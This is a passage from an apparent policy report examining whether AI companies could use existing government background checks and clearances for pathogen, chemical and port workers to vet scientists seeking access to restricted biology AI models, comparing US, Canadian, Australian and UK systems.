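The council doubted testing partly because of how many people a test would misjudge. Its National Academies chapter, *Issues Related to Personnel Reliability*, used an example from an earlier study of polygraphs. In the example, 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, take a lie detector test that is quite accurate by the standards of such tests. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, it also fails 1,598 loyal employees, and setting it to fail only about 40 loyal employees lets eight of the ten spies pass.

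Psychological tests have the same problem, made worse because it is unclear what they should look for. The National Academies cited research that found mental illness is no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population. Workplace honesty tests predict petty theft and absenteeism with some success, but nobody had compared their results with the behaviour that worries security agencies.

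The chapter also warned about complacency. A shop that starts testing job applicants for honesty might switch off its cameras and end up with more theft. An AI company could make the same mistake by relaxing its monitoring of users who have passed a government check.

### What a pass says about intent

The same arithmetic applies to the FBI check. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody knows how many applicants intend harm or how many of them the check stops.

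Suppose that 1 applicant in 10,000 intends harm, and that a records check stops 10 per cent of these people and 0.4 per cent of everyone else. Out of 100,000 applicants, ten intend harm. The check stops one of them and about 400 harmless people. The other nine pass, along with roughly 99,590 harmless applicants, so the proportion who intend harm falls from 1 in 10,000 among all applicants to about 0.9 in 10,000 among those who pass.

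The general formula is:

**Risk among those who pass = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]**

Here p is the share of applicants with harmful intent, d is the share of those people the check stops, and f is the share of everyone else it stops. When harmful intent is rare and nearly everyone passes, the denominator is close to one, so the fraction is roughly p(1 − d), the original risk multiplied by the share of dangerous people the check misses.

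| Share of harmful applicants stopped | Harmful people per 10,000 who pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

A pass therefore makes it much less likely that someone is dangerous only if the check catches most dangerous applicants. If it caught 90 per cent of them, someone who passed would be a tenth as likely to be dangerous as an average applicant. A search of criminal, immigration and intelligence records seems unlikely to catch that many of the people planning a first offence, though it might catch that many known members of terrorist groups.

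In the polygraph example, the sensitive setting leaves two spies among the 8,394 employees who pass, which cuts the risk from 10 in 10,000 to about 2.4 in 10,000, but it also fails 16 per cent of the loyal staff. By contrast, the FBI check rejects very few people, so it probably misses most of those with hidden intentions.

The formula leaves out deterrence, which would lower the share of dangerous people among applicants before the check began. It also treats intent as fixed, which is probably its biggest weakness. The Army hired Ivins in 1980, 21 years before the anthrax letters. By the government's account, his motive grew out of professional trouble in the months before the attacks, so even a perfect test of his intentions when he was hired might have found no intent to mail anthrax.

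### The Tier 1 rules

In July 2010 President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13546, which told the agencies to identify the select agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and tighten security for those. The resulting Tier 1 group included anthrax, plague, smallpox, Ebola and the toxin that causes botulism. The agencies issued the new rules in October 2012, and the requirements for Tier 1 laboratories took effect the following spring.

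Suppose the postdoctoral researcher who works on brucellosis moves to an anthrax project at the same university. She still needs her access approval, but the university must also carry out a suitability assessment before she can start. It might verify her qualifications, call her previous supervisors and interview her about how she handles safety rules. The regulations require the university to have a procedure for this, but they don't prescribe a psychological test or set a pass mark.

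The assessment continues for as long as she has access. The university must monitor her suitability and have a system for her to report her own problems and for her colleagues to report concerns about her. The problems can be ordinary, such as a new medication or a bereavement that makes it unsafe for her to handle anthrax for a few weeks.

Other Tier 1 rules support the monitoring. The table of requirements in *Pathogen Security* shows that laboratories must hold yearly briefings on recognising and reporting suspicious behaviour and enrol the monitored staff in an occupational health programme. The Responsible Official must share relevant information with the laboratory's safety and security staff, and the laboratory needs a plan for telling the police about suspected crimes. These rules address a weakness in the Ivins case, where different people knew different things about him.

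This is less than supporters of a full reliability programme wanted. It gives employers a lot of discretion, so two universities could reach different decisions about the same scientist. An outsider told only that someone had passed a Tier 1 assessment would not know whether it involved a thorough interview or a brief form.

### Why the employer matters

A Tier 1 assessment could improve on the FBI check by catching some of the people that check misses. In the illustrative example, if continuing monitoring caught half of the dangerous people who had passed the records check, the remaining risk would fall from 0.9 to about 0.45 in 10,000. Nobody has measured how many it catches. But the National Academies found that attackers rarely act on impulse and often give signals beforehand, which gives some reason for optimism.

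People who see the attacker regularly can see those signals. A supervisor can notice that someone has started working alone at night and ask why. Colleagues hear threats and know whether a person has always been odd or has changed in the past month. This kind of everyday oversight led the Army to suspend Ivins in March 2008 over a laboratory accident, although the FBI had been watching him for some time by then.

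Reporting can fail even where the rules require it. The NSABB expected students to be reluctant to report senior scientists, and Ivins was a senior scientist. People also weigh whether their manager will treat the matter fairly and whether a report will end a friend's career. The 2026 paper *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends confidential reporting channels and accessible mental health care, and warns that heavy surveillance can discourage staff from raising concerns. A good laboratory makes it easy for staff to step back from dangerous work for a while without being punished.

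An AI company is poorly placed to do any of this. It can see what a scientist types, which a university usually can't, and might notice a worrying series of questions. But it doesn't know if the scientist has begun threatening co-workers or stopped attending meetings, and the scientist's colleagues have no particular reason to tell it. A company that accepted a Tier 1 assessment would rely on the laboratory to keep watching the scientist and tell the company what it saw.

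## Whether an approval can be used outside the laboratory

A scientist's access approval can transfer from one registered laboratory to another, but an AI company cannot look it up because the government runs no service for outside enquiries. Congress also created the approval for people who work with pathogens, which limits its other uses.

### A laboratory has to ask first

Under the law behind the check, section 262a of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, a registered entity may give access to select agents only to people it decides have a legitimate need to handle or use them. It then sends those people's names to the government. Wanting fuller answers from an AI model doesn't count as a legitimate need.

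In principle, a scientist can seek approval without a laboratory's request by registering in her own name as a sole proprietor. The FBI then checks her much as it would check a university's employee. But she must have a lawful purpose for possessing, using or transferring select agents, and must complete the same registration as a university, so hardly anyone would do this just to use an AI model.

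Laboratories also have some choice about whom to put forward for approval. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories can admit cleaners, repair staff and visitors who aren't approved, as long as an approved person escorts them and they can't get hold of an agent. One university might therefore seek approval for a repair technician whom another university would escort.

The FBI checks only people who are lawfully in the United States. A virologist from Brazil could therefore get an approval while visiting a laboratory in Texas, but she couldn't apply from São Paulo in order to use an AI model there.

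If AI companies made the approval valuable, some scientists would probably ask their laboratories to request it for them even though they had no need for a pathogen. A laboratory that agreed would break the legitimate-need rule and give one more person clearance to access its pathogens. A measure intended to make AI safer could therefore weaken pathogen security.

### Moving between laboratories

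A scientist keeps the same identifying number when she changes jobs, but the number doesn't show whether she has an approval now. Someone whose access ended two years ago can still quote her number.

If a scientist has a current approval at one laboratory, a second laboratory can contact the first and add the scientist to its own registration without a new FBI check. Few people use this arrangement. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held 9,225 approvals, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, so at most 323 people, under 4 per cent, had approval at more than one place.

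The federal rule on access in the eCFR also covers visits. An approved scientist can ask the government, through her Responsible Official, to provide her approval status to another registered entity for a set period. If her access ends, her Responsible Official must immediately tell the Responsible Official at the laboratory she is visiting.

A scientist can ask the government to confirm her approval to another organization, which is warned if her status later changes. This process already provides most of what a portable credential needs. But the receiving organization must also be registered with the select agent program, and an AI company that keeps no select agents has no basis for registering.

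### How an approval ends

The programme's online system reminds the Responsible Official 180, 90, 60 and 45 days before an approval reaches its three-year limit. The CDC or the Department of Agriculture can cancel the approval sooner if relevant new information turns up. The laboratory can also end a person's access whenever it decides she no longer needs it.

When a laboratory removes someone, the change takes effect as soon as the programme receives the notice, without an official's approval. A letter confirming a scientist's approval can therefore be out of date on the same day she obtains it.

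Most approvals probably end for innocent reasons. People finish projects, graduate or change jobs, and sometimes their laboratory leaves the programme. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organisations withdrew their registrations, and the three that did so in 2024 said they no longer needed select agents. An AI company that learned only that an approval had ended would have no grounds for treating the person as a risk.

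It is less clear what happens to the records. The programme tells laboratories that it removes all the paperwork, personal details and fingerprints from the person's check. But CDC's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2020), a public notice about the agency's records on individuals, gives a general retention period of ten years. Perhaps the file from the check leaves the active system, but the CDC keeps an archived record that the person was once approved.

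Once a scientist's access has ended, her old check can't support a new approval, so she must send a new form and new fingerprints if she later joins another registered laboratory. Her check carries over if the new laboratory adds her before the old one removes her, but if there is a gap between the two jobs, she apparently has to start again.

### What an AI company can find out today

An AI company can't query the programme's database. The Federal Select Agent Program's *What is eFSAP?* describes a portal that the programme and the organisations it regulates use through secure accounts. Within government, the CDC limits routine access to staff and contractors who work on oversight and hold a suitable clearance.

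A freedom-of-information request wouldn't work either, because section 262a forbids agencies to release the national database or laboratories' registration documents in response to one. The ban applies only to such requests, so it doesn't stop an agency from confirming a scientist's status with her agreement.

The Privacy Act is a broader obstacle. It generally prevents federal agencies from disclosing a person's records without her written consent, but it allows "routine uses" that the agency has announced in advance. The CDC's 2020 notice, which was still current when HHS last reviewed its *CDC SORNs* page in April 2023, lists twelve of these, including disclosures for disease outbreaks, litigation, law enforcement and data breaches. None would let the CDC tell a private company whether one of its customers has an approval. The closest allows disclosures to help judge someone's trustworthiness,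 but only to federal and state agencies, and only in connection with select agents.

Scientists also sign a consent statement on the FBI's application form. It lets the Justice Department share the results of the check with the health and agriculture departments, their contractors, and other government bodies with relevant jurisdiction. The Justice Department can share them with a private organisation only if it thinks this is necessary to get information or cooperation that would help judge whether the applicant is suitable to handle select agents. The FBI could therefore tell an AI company about a scientist's check while asking what she had typed into its model, but the company couldn't rely on the consent statement to get her results from the FBI.

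The statement ends with a broader consent to share the scientist's information, as needed, to support law enforcement and national security efforts that protect public health and safety. A government lawyer might argue that keeping dangerous AI capabilities from the wrong people is one of these efforts. This seems a stretch, because the company would be vetting its own customers and the scientist signed the form to work in a laboratory. A separate consent that mentioned AI companies would be much safer.

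A scientist can already get her own record. She writes to the CDC with her name, address and signature, plus her identifying number if she knows it, and either has the signature notarised or certifies her identity in writing. She can then show the record to anyone, but an AI company would see only her status on the day the CDC copied the file.

### A postdoctoral researcher joins a start-up

Suppose a postdoctoral researcher is six months into a three-year approval at a university when she takes a job at a start-up. The company uses AI to design vaccines and keeps no pathogens. In her last week at the university, she asks the Responsible Official for a letter. He truthfully writes that she has an access approval with two and a half years left.

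On a researcher's last day, the university takes back her keycard, the Responsible Official removes her from its registration, and her approval ends. The FBI tells applicants on its form that it will use their details to search its databases for as long as they remain in the programme, so it presumably stops monitoring her then.

The start-up can't take over the approval, because it isn't registered and has no select agents to register. Even if it decided to work with them, it might wait a long time for registration. Of the seven new registrations the programme approved in 2024, six had been pending since earlier years, one since 2019.

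Three months into the new job, she applies to an AI company for its restricted biology model and attaches the letter. The letter is genuine, and everything in it was true when the official signed it. But a company that took it at face value would wrongly believe that:

- she has an approval now and will keep it for more than two years
- the FBI would find out if the police arrested her
- a registered laboratory is supervising her work and would act on signs of trouble
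- somebody would tell the company if her approval ended.

The letter is still good evidence that a search of federal records found nothing disqualifying when she got her approval nine months earlier. A company that wanted only a fairly recent background check might reasonably accept it, provided the company didn't treat it as proof of her current status.

The company could also make the opposite mistake. If it insisted on a current approval, it would have to refuse her from the day after she left the university, even though her character, skills and intentions had not changed. If the university had kept her on as a guest researcher with a real need for its anthrax samples, she would still have an approval, even if she spent four days a week on unrelated work at the start-up. The approval depends on her laboratory work, which may be a poor guide to whether she should have access to the model.

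### A letter or a live query

A scientist could already get a letter from the Responsible Official. The letter can also include details that a yes-or-no answer from the government would not, such as what she works on and whether she has passed a suitability assessment for Tier 1 agents.

A signed confirmation of an approval is hard to authenticate. The company would have to establish that the laboratory is registered and that the signer is its Responsible Official, and it couldn't get the programme's records to check either point. The officials also change often. In 2024 the programme approved 46 registration amendments in the category for changing a Responsible Official, and 230 organisations were registered at the end of that year. A careful company would telephone the university on a number it had found independently, but some universities might refuse to discuss their pathogen work with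 a stranger.

In a live query, the company would send the scientist's name, date of birth and identifying number to the government, with her consent, and receive a yes or no. A yes would be current, and it wouldn't reveal where she works or which agents she handles. If the company repeated the query every week, it would learn within about a week that an approval had ended. In the example, a company relying on the letter could treat an ended approval as valid for two and a half years.

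If a company asked the government whether a scientist has an approval, a "no" would be difficult to interpret. She might never have applied, might be between jobs, or might be a restricted person. The government shouldn't give the reason, because it could be a psychiatric commitment or an old conviction. The company would have to treat a "no" as meaning only that she lacks this credential, and let her qualify some other way.

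The scientist would also need to confirm each request through an account that only she controlled, so that no one else could use her details. One of the proposed digital credentials for researchers might let her do this.

Privacy is another problem. Each AI company would build up a list of people with access to dangerous pathogens, a list that thieves and foreign intelligence services would want. The government would also learn which scientists wanted restricted AI models.

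A cheaper compromise is a letter in which the Responsible Official promises to email the company when the scientist's access ends. This could work well for a trial with a few universities. It could easily fail on a larger scale, because each official would have to remember which companies had received letters about which staff, and current rules don't require officials to tell an AI company anything. For thousands of users, a live query would be more reliable.

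### What would need a change in the law

Some of these arrangements need only the scientist's agreement, while others would need new rules or an Act of Congress.

| Arrangement | What it would take |
|---|---|
| A scientist shows a company her own CDC record | Her decision |
| A Responsible Official confirms her status by letter | Her consent and the laboratory's cooperation |
| The government answers a query about a scientist who has agreed to it | Her written consent and an agency willing to run the service |
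| The government answers queries without each scientist's consent | A new routine use, announced in a public notice |
| Responsible Officials must warn AI companies when access ends | New regulations, if existing law allows them |
| The FBI checks biologists who need only AI access | Legislation |
| The FBI keeps monitoring people after they leave the programme, for AI companies' benefit | Probably legislation |

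Consent allows the CDC to answer a company but doesn't oblige it to, so even the live query with consent depends on an agency having the money and being willing to do it. The government could collect consent without legislation by changing the FBI's form, for which the Department of Justice already has to renew its authorisation at least every three years. But scientists have to complete that form to do their jobs, and many would feel they had no real choice about an extra clause, so a separate optional form would be fairer.

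The procedure for adding a routine use is easy. In 2020 the CDC added five by publishing a notice and inviting comments for 30 days. But legally, a routine use must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the records. The CDC gives that purpose as tracking select agents to prevent threats to public health. Vetting AI users might help prevent such threats, but it does not involve tracking agents, so a scientist who objected would have a reasonable case. The notice also covers only the CDC's records, and the Department of Agriculture would have to act separately for its own.

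Regulators could try to extend the rule on laboratory visits so that AI companies could receive a scientist's approval status and any later warning. They would first have to show that a statute about possessing, using and transferring pathogens lets them impose duties for the benefit of AI companies, and it is far from obvious that it does.

Only Congress could open the check itself to biologists who don't need select agents. Section 262a requires the Attorney General to search government databases "for the sole purpose" of determining whether people put forward by laboratories fall into the listed categories. The agricultural statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, contains the same phrase, so Congress would probably have to amend both.

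Under that phrase, an AI company can probably recognise an existing approval if the holder agrees, but probably can't have the FBI run a new check for the company's own purposes. The phrase restricts why the FBI may search, and doesn't mention what a scientist may do with an approval she already has. Someone might still read it as forbidding any reuse of the result.

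## Checks on pathogen workers in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom

Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom also check people who work with dangerous pathogens, but what a scientist receives after passing differs by country. In Canada, she receives her own clearance. In Australia, she receives a result that another employer can confirm with the government. In the United Kingdom, ministers can have her excluded from a laboratory, but if they don't, she receives no proof that she passed.

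### Who needs a Canadian clearance

The Canadian clearance covers what the government calls security sensitive biological agents. These are dangerous human pathogens and toxins that appear on an export control list published by the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that tries to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Toxins count only above set quantities.

Under Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act*, nobody may enter the part of a laboratory licensed for these agents without a security clearance or a cleared escort. An escort can supervise only one person at a time and must stay in the same room. Someone whose clearance the government has refused, suspended or revoked can't go in even with an escort.

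The scientist applies for herself through an online portal, and the laboratory's licence holder must endorse her need for access. She gives her fingerprints, her addresses and employers for the past five years, and details of any long trips abroad. She must also identify her spouse or partner and any former partner from the past five years. According to the Government of Canada's *Biosecurity* guidance, officials use these details to look for worrying associations.

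Since January 2024, new applicants have also had to supply police checks for any foreign address they list (Public Health Agency of Canada, *Changes to the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act security clearance application process*, 2024). This covers some of what the FBI check misses, since that check searches criminal records from only one foreign country. A researcher who had just moved from Brazil would need a Brazilian police check. If she had left Brazil six years ago, she wouldn't have to list her address there, and a conviction might go unnoticed.

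### How Canada decides

Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015) require checks of the applicant's criminal record, police files (including intelligence) and credit history, as well as a security assessment by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, the country's domestic intelligence agency.

The health minister must then decide whether the applicant poses an "undue risk" to public health, safety or security, and must grant the clearance if the applicant does not. Applicants must be at least 18, and a refusal or revocation generally rules them out for five years. Otherwise, nothing on a person's record leads to automatic refusal. Officials consider how serious an offence was, how long ago it happened and the circumstances behind it. A chemist with a thirty-year-old conviction for car theft might well get a Canadian clearance, even though the FBI could have to restrict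 the same person.

Officials also consider whether there are reasonable grounds to suspect the applicant of involvement in terrorism, organised crime or the misuse of pathogens, and whether she associates with people involved in these. They ask whether someone could induce her to do harm. They also consider any false statements in her application and any foreign government's refusal to give her an equivalent clearance.

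The question about inducement could be especially useful to an AI company, because it can apply to someone with a clean record whose debts or family circumstances make her easy to pressure. None of the American categories of restricted person covers such a case. But officials may have little evidence for judging it. The US biosecurity advisory board objected to credit checks because a graduate student's loans mostly reflect her age, and that objection applies in Canada too.

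Canada has no equivalent of the American bar on nationals of certain countries, although its officials have argued about how much nationality should matter. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Evaluation of the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act and Regulations Framework* (2022) cites an internal paper that found no clear link between nationality and the mishandling of pathogens. The greater concern in the paper was that foreign governments would exploit people's emotional ties to get them to steal intellectual property. Most of the other federal departments consulted wanted officials to consider nationality and length of residence, because the police and intelligence services know little about someone with no history in Canada.

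### How long a Canadian clearance lasts

A clearance lasts up to five years, and the minister must set its length according to the risk the holder poses. A short clearance might therefore mean that officials had doubts about the holder.

Between applications, the government relies heavily on reports from clearance holders and laboratories. Holders must report any criminal conviction, and a laboratory that bars a holder must report the decision and its reasons. The minister can suspend a clearance in response to new information, and must revoke it if the holder now poses an undue risk.

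Most federal officials consulted for the 2022 evaluation wanted continuous vetting, because a person's finances, marriage or mental health can change greatly in five years. The FBI check looks better on this point because the FBI automatically receives notice of later arrests. Canada amended its law in March 2026, partly to improve security screening, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada strengthens oversight and security* (2026). The regulations in force in September 2026 still required holders to report their own convictions.

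Getting a clearance can be slow. One applicant in the 2022 evaluation waited seven months, but the share of decisions made within the government's target time had risen from 45 per cent in 2017–18 to 92 per cent in 2019–20.

Canada had 439 active clearances on 31 March 2019, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *PHAC Biosecurity Program Annual Report 2018–2019*. This is about a twentieth of the number of people with American access approvals at the end of 2024. The published summary of the agency's *Evaluation of the Biosecurity Program 2019-2020 to 2024-2025* (2026) doesn't give a newer figure.

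### Taking the clearance to another laboratory

The Canadian clearance belongs to the scientist. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act Security Clearance Reminders* say she can use it at any licensed facility that endorses her, and several can endorse her at once. A new laboratory has to confirm that she needs access, but she doesn't have to repeat the searches.

If the postdoctoral researcher who left her university for a vaccine start-up had worked in Toronto, the university would have withdrawn its endorsement when her contract ended. But the Canadian regulations don't cancel a clearance just because a job ends, so she would apparently have kept hers until it expired. In the United States, her approval would have ended as soon as the university removed her.

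An AI company would still have trouble relying on her clearance. She could show the company the expiry date in her portal account, but the clearance transfers only between licensed laboratories. If the minister later revoked it, the government would notify the laboratories that had endorsed her but not the AI company.

In Canada, a clearance from another Canadian department or a foreign government may support an application for a pathogen clearance, but it doesn't replace one. Some laboratories complained about this in the consultations for the 2022 evaluation.

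### Appealing in Canada

A scientist who is refused a clearance, or loses one, has 30 days to ask the minister to reconsider. She gets written reasons and can submit new information and argue her case. Her grounds for challenge are broader than those of an American applicant, who has to show that the decision was factually wrong.

The review is weak because the same minister decides again. When a laboratory contests the loss of its licence, the minister must refer the dispute to a committee of three experts, one of whom the laboratory chooses. The Act doesn't provide such a committee for individuals. If the refusal stands, the scientist can't reapply for five years unless some of the information it was based on turns out to be false.

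### Australia's background check

Australia divides its security sensitive biological agents into two tiers. People who handle Tier 1 agents, the more dangerous group, must pass a National Health Security check, according to the Australian CDC's *SSBA* (2026) fact sheet. People who can enter the facilities that handle these agents or see sensitive information about them must also pass the check. The check is recommended for Tier 2.

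Officials had noticed that IT staff in Canada could read floor plans or inventories of dangerous agents without a pathogen clearance. Requiring checks for people who see sensitive information closes this gap.

AusCheck, a government background-checking service, coordinates Australia's checks on pathogen workers. One part of the check compares the applicant's criminal history with a list of relevant offences. The other is a national security assessment for links to terrorism, politically motivated violence or high-risk groups. People who already hold a sufficiently high national security clearance don't need the check, so Australia accepts a credential issued for another purpose.

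The criminal history part uses fixed thresholds. AusCheck's *Apply for a National Health Security (NHS) background check* lists three results:

- **Eligible:** no relevant offences, or fewer than three in the past ten years, with no prison sentence
- **Qualified:** three or more relevant offences in the past ten years, with no prison sentence
- **Adverse:** a relevant offence with a prison sentence.

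A scientist found "eligible" can therefore have two recent convictions. A suspended prison sentence counts as imprisonment under the Department of Health and Ageing's *Security Sensitive Biological Agent (SSBA) Standards* (2013). Applicants can respond to a proposed adverse result before AusCheck finalises it, and can appeal if they think AusCheck made a mistake.

In Australia, a scientist's employer uses the result of her AusCheck background check to decide whether she can work with the agents. If the result is "qualified", AusCheck sends the employer details of her offences. Two laboratories could therefore reach different decisions about the same person.

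The check is valid for two years, and the scientist must report any new relevant conviction within two business days. A newly registered laboratory can let its first staff start work before their results arrive, much as the United States did during its backlog in 2003.

If she moves to another registered organisation, her authorisation to handle the agents doesn't transfer, because it depends partly on training at a particular laboratory. With her consent, the new employer can contact AusCheck to confirm her existing check result and use that. An "eligible" result can transfer for up to two years and a "qualified" one for up to a year.

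This is close to the live query that an AI company would want from the American government. But the service is for organisations registered to handle these agents, so AusCheck would need permission to extend it to AI companies. The guidance on the check from AusCheck and the Australian CDC does not include the number of people with a current result.

### Britain's power to exclude

The British system puts duties on laboratories rather than requiring scientists to obtain a clearance. Under Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which Parliament passed soon after the anthrax letters, a laboratory must notify the government before it keeps or uses a listed pathogen or toxin.

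The police can then require the laboratory to identify everyone with access. After that, the laboratory may admit only the people it has named, and must give the police details of anyone new before letting them in. This lets the authorities look into each person, but the Act doesn't specify which records they must search or which facts should count against someone.

The government can order the laboratory to keep a named person out if it thinks this is necessary on national security grounds. That person can appeal to the Pathogens Access Appeal Commission, a tribunal created by the Act. The commission applies the principles of judicial review, so it considers whether the government's decision was lawful and reasonable rather than deciding afresh whether the person is dangerous.

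Part 7 gives no certificate or clearance to a scientist who isn't excluded. She may not know whether the police checked her. The lack of an order against her could mean that they found nothing, found something too weak to act on, or never searched. Some British laboratories also require national security vetting, which gives staff a clearance but is separate from Part 7.

There are therefore no holders to count. The nearest equivalent would be the number of names that laboratories have given the police, which Part 7 doesn't require anyone to publish.

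### Fixed rules and overall judgement

The three countries differ on nearly everything that would matter to an outsider relying on the result.

| | Canada | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the decision | Overall judgement of "undue risk" | Fixed thresholds for offences, a security assessment, then the employer's decision | The government's judgement about national security |
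| Records searched | Criminal records, police and intelligence files, credit history | Relevant offences and links to terrorism or other high-risk groups | Not set by the Act |
| Repeat checks | New application at least every five years, with convictions reported in between | New check every two years, with convictions reported in between | No renewal, but the government can exclude someone at any time |
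| What the scientist has | A personal clearance | A result that another registered organisation can confirm | Nothing |

Fixed rules make a pass easier to interpret. An AI company could read the American categories or the Australian thresholds and know roughly what the analysts had ruled out. It could infer from a Canadian clearance that officials had looked at more information and were satisfied, but it would not know what they had found or how close they came to refusing.

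Officials who use judgement can make the right decision where a fixed rule would not. They can admit a chemist who stole a car as a teenager, and exclude someone with no convictions whose partner belongs to a terrorist group. The American rules would exclude the second person only if an agency suspected her of being knowingly involved, or if officials used their general power to refuse access.

But judgement also leaves more room for prejudice and inconsistency. An Iranian doctoral student on a visa can't pass the American check. Canada would assess her individually, which is fairer if the officials judge well. But they might refuse her because she has family in Iran, and she would find it hard to prove that they had misjudged the risk.

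It is also unclear whether checks that rely on judgement catch a larger share of dangerous people. Canada's searches seem likely to catch some whom the FBI would miss, because they also cover applicants' associates and vulnerability to pressure, but the 2022 evaluation didn't measure this. It noted that nobody had reported a missing, lost or stolen security sensitive agent since 2017–18, though locks and inspections could also explain that.

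### What an AI company could learn

An AI company would learn more about a person from the Canadian clearance than from the Australian or British checks. The Australian result would be less informative, but easier to confirm and no more than two years old. The best credential for a company would combine the Canadian assessment with a verification process like AusCheck's transfer process and automatic notice of arrests like the FBI's, but no country offers all three.

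Neither Canada's required searches nor Australia's check covers psychiatric records or interviews with colleagues. Bruce Ivins, who had no convictions and was getting treatment voluntarily, could probably have passed both for most of his career. The Australian standards deal with behaviour separately from the background check, much as American laboratories assess the suitability of staff who work with the most dangerous agents.

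The checks also provide little evidence of what someone would do with an AI model. Canada has asked all new applicants for a curriculum vitae since September 2023, but reading one does not test a person's expertise. A Canadian laboratory's endorsement confirms only that a scientist needs to enter a particular room, but does not establish that she has a good reason for what she asks a model.

A company that accepted all these government checks would also treat equally experienced scientists differently depending on their country. A Canadian could show her clearance, and an Australian could ask AusCheck to confirm her result if the government allowed it, but a British scientist who had worked safely with plague for twenty years would have to qualify some other way.

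## How US chemical plants and ports reused existing checks

From 2015 to 2023, American chemical plants could screen workers for known terrorist ties by relying on a card the government had issued for work at ports. An AI company that accepted a select agent approval would similarly rely on a federal check made for another purpose.

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007. By 2023 it had designated about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, mainly because of the quantity and concentration of the chemicals they held, according to *Chemical Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

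High-risk plants had to check the backgrounds of staff and unescorted visitors who could reach restricted areas or critical equipment. A company can run a credit check on a worker, but it can't search the government's watchlist of people linked to terrorism. So in December 2015 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, started a personnel surety programme to search the list for companies. The programme first covered the plants at greatest risk, and CISA extended it to all high-risk plants in July 2019.

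### Four ways to check a worker

| Option | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Direct vetting | The plant sent CISA details such as the worker's name and date of birth, and CISA compared them with the watchlist |
| Earlier Homeland Security vetting | The plant sent details of a credential the worker already had, such as a driver's endorsement for hazardous materials, and CISA confirmed electronically that the worker was enrolled |
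| Electronic check of a port card | The plant used a card reader to confirm that the worker's card was valid |
| Visual check | Plant staff looked at a credential from any federal programme that periodically checked its members against the watchlist |

Plants could combine these options, according to the Federal Register (2019) notice of the full programme. CISA warned that a visual check was less secure, because someone looking at a card may not notice that it is fake or that the government has revoked it.

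Reuse was fairly simple because the programme only had to establish whether each worker was on the watchlist. A plant could rely on another programme's watchlist check whatever its purpose, but still had to judge the rest of the worker's background itself.

### Thirteen matches

Homeland Security says the programme vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or roughly one in 38,000. CISA officials told GAO that 500,000 people were under continuous vetting when the programme ended, so the total vetted over its lifetime may have been higher.

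The programme cost CISA about $500,000 a year, or around $8 per person vetted and $300,000 per match. These figures exclude what the plants spent.

The 13 matches show that a few people the government had linked to terrorism had, or wanted, access to dangerous chemicals. Their employers couldn't have discovered those links alone. The matches can't be counted as foiled attacks, because a person can be on the watchlist without a conviction or a plan to attack a chemical plant.

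If watchlisted people were as rare among the 8,902 scientists and other staff with select agent access approvals as among chemical workers, the expected number of matches would be about 0.2. It is therefore unsurprising that the FBI restricted nobody for terrorist links in 2024, although the two workforces may differ.

### The programme loses its legal authority

Congress had authorised the chemical programme for a limited period. The House voted 409 to 1 to renew the authorisation, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). The authorisation expired on 28 July 2023.

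CISA closed the online portal plants had used to submit names. Guards could still look at workers' existing credentials, but CISA could no longer validate them or approve new ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*. CISA had been vetting about 9,000 names a month. Four months after the lapse, it estimated that plants had made access decisions about 36,000 people without this vetting.

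Because the programme had lapsed, the White House budget office refused in November 2024 to renew CISA's permission to collect workers' details until Congress reauthorised the programme, as Chemical Facility Security News (2024) reported.

The government had not restored the vetting by September 2026, when GAO recommended that CISA find a way for plants to vet staff voluntarily. CISA officials had told GAO that the gap posed significant risks, and the companies and trade associations GAO interviewed called it their biggest security challenge since the lapse. Homeland Security rejected the recommendation, citing legal, privacy and resource problems, but GAO stood by it.

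That refusal is a discouraging precedent for AI companies, which would also be asking an agency to vet people without a law that requires it. The agency would have even less idea how many names to expect, since CISA at least knew which 3,200 plants had been in the old programme.

### What the port card proves

Congress required the port card, the Transportation Worker Identification Credential, in 2002 for people who need to enter secure areas of ports and ships without an escort. About 2.3 million people held one in December 2025, according to GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026). That is roughly 260 times the number who held a select agent approval a year earlier.

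The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks applicants' fingerprints against the FBI's criminal records. It also searches immigration records, terrorist watchlists, warrants, and a biometric database with information from several departments. Some crimes, including murder and espionage, bar a person permanently, while others bar them temporarily. Applicants can appeal or ask for a waiver.

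The card costs $124 and generally lasts five years, during which the TSA monitors holders almost continuously. If it finds that someone is no longer eligible, it adds the card to a public Canceled Card List, which also covers lost and stolen cards. Anyone can download the list or scan a card with a free app. A card reader checks the list too, and confirms that the TSA issued the card, that the card hasn't expired, and that the holder's fingerprint matches.

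A port or plant can look for a card number on a downloaded public list without telling the government whom it is checking. A live query, which an AI company might want for select agent approvals, lacks this advantage.

But many ports don't check cards against the cancelled list. The Coast Guard, which enforces the card rules, currently requires card readers only at terminals for ships that carry 1,000 or more passengers, which in practice means cruise terminals. For facilities that handle the most dangerous cargoes, it has postponed the requirement until 2029. None of the ten port security committees GAO interviewed reported using the free app. One committee described a worker who used his father's card, because his own was on the cancelled list, at a facility that had no reader to catch him.

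Technical changes have also caused trouble. In July 2024 the TSA moved the list to a new server address, which made the Coast Guard's own readers obsolete. Coast Guard inspectors were still checking cards by eye in May 2026. Officials at one port said they had spent $500,000 replacing more than 100 readers after a change in how readers download the list.

### Fake cards and unread warnings

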